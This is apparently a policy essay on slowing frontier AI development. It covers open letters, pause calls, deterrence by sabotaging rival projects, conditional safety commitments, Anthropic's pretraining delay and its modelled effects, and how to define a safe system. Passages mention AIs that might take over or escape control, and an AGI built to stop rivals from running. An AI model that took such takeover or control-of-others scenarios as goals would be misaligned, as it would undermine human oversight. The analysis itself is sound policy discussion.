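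Support for some kind of slowdown grew quickly in 2026. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They wrote that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). In November the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, because he thought AIs might be able to take over within six to twelve months (thezvi, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less sure that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the harm, but they also want governments to prepare for one without putting cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage.

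Governments have been less receptive to a slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei first proposed one in September, Donald Trump rejected it on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins, and Xi Jinping called it a Cold War playbook. The United States and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but is far from a treaty limiting what either may build.

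### Deterrence

States might also restrain one another without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if a rival tried to build an AI that could dominate a major power or escape everyone's control, that power would sabotage the project, at first through spying and cyberattacks and as a last resort by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

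One difficulty is knowing when to act. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a training run that will produce a superintelligence may look much like one that won't. If a state watches 20 large projects a year and has a 5% chance of mistaking each harmless one for a mortal threat, it will have about one false alarm a year, and each could start a war. A state that waits until it is certain may wait too long, especially if the decisive advance is a better algorithm that needs no new data centre.

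Supporters answer that a state could vary the severity of its sabotage, quietly corrupting some code in doubtful cases and saving more drastic measures for clear ones. Governments could also agree in advance on what would provoke a response, and allow inspections so that rivals had less reason to guess. These precautions are sensible, but they would make the arrangement start to resemble the treaty it was meant to replace.

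Deterrence also works best on people who understand the threat. It might dissuade a government from seeking dominance, but it would do less to stop a company that believed its new model was harmless, or a small group running stolen code in an ordinary building. In 2021 Yudkowsky hoped that security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing an AGI's code and running it was as bad as a full nuclear launch. Unless states share some belief like that, they won't agree on what to deter.

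### What developers have done

Some AI companies have made their safety commitments depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI updated its framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, says that Anthropic's first promise to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and that Anthropic would therefore never have to keep it.

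There is a reasonable case for such clauses. Once a rival has released something dangerous, one company's restraint does little to protect the public, as the example of ten developers shows, and the company may lose the influence it needs to improve matters. But these clauses let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. They would be less harmful if the company first had to show that its own release wouldn't make things worse, and had to restore its safeguards once the rival restored its own.

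Companies have also paused on their own, as OpenAI did in September 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, acknowledges that this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage and calls for shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Yet 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI released its Astra model even after outside testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

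On the same day in November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

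These measures would postpone dangerous AI by very different amounts, according to estimates that all come from the AI Futures Project's model:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

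The figures are medians, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Six weeks shrink to a few days because the company's other research continues in the meantime. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait. During the wait, researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Either way, the delay is far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

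Anthropic's delay, then, gained almost no time, but it was mainly meant to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. If that protection stops a thief from running a copy without safeguards, it removes one of the competitors in Yudkowsky's account, which could help more than many months of delay. Outsiders can't tell whether it will. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or decides when the work is good enough.

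Amodei also theorizes that one developer can make the others safer through what he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. There is some evidence for the theory. After Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to its employees', OpenAI said it would give evaluators access too. In the example of ten developers, halving the others' risk does far more good than making one's own system perfectly safe.

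A developer has to stay near the front to have much influence, but staying there speeds up the race. Amodei concedes this. thezvi thinks it makes the strategy not worth pursuing, since Anthropic encourages others to hurry towards superintelligence as well as to adopt its precautions, which he considers woefully inadequate. Whether he is right depends on how fast the others would have gone without Anthropic, which is very hard to know.

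### One system or the whole situation

The careful developer's AGI, with its 1% risk, might reasonably count as safe, but releasing it could still be a terrible decision. Suppose that five of its nine careless rivals will finish whatever happens, and the other four will finish only if the careful developer's success shows them how. If the careful developer never releases its AGI, the total risk is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If it does, the total is 87%. Nearly all of the 20 percentage points added come from the four extra rivals that finish. If the careful developer's AGI could reliably prevent the other nine from running, releasing it first would cut the total to 1%.

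Soares tried to put both questions into one definition by requiring a safe AGI to be useful enough to end the acute risk period. This keeps attention on what matters most to him, but it oddly implies that a harmless and moderately useful AGI isn't safe, because it can't control anybody else. It also encourages developers to build something powerful enough to control everybody, which many people would consider unsafe.

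It is clearer to call a *system* safe when its conditional risk is low enough, and to estimate the danger of the *situation* separately. The two aren't fully independent, because a system's risk depends on who gives it orders, how well its owners protect it from theft, and what other AIs it has to deal with. A safety claim should state those conditions. A developer deciding whether to release an AGI also needs to estimate how much the release would change everyone's total risk.
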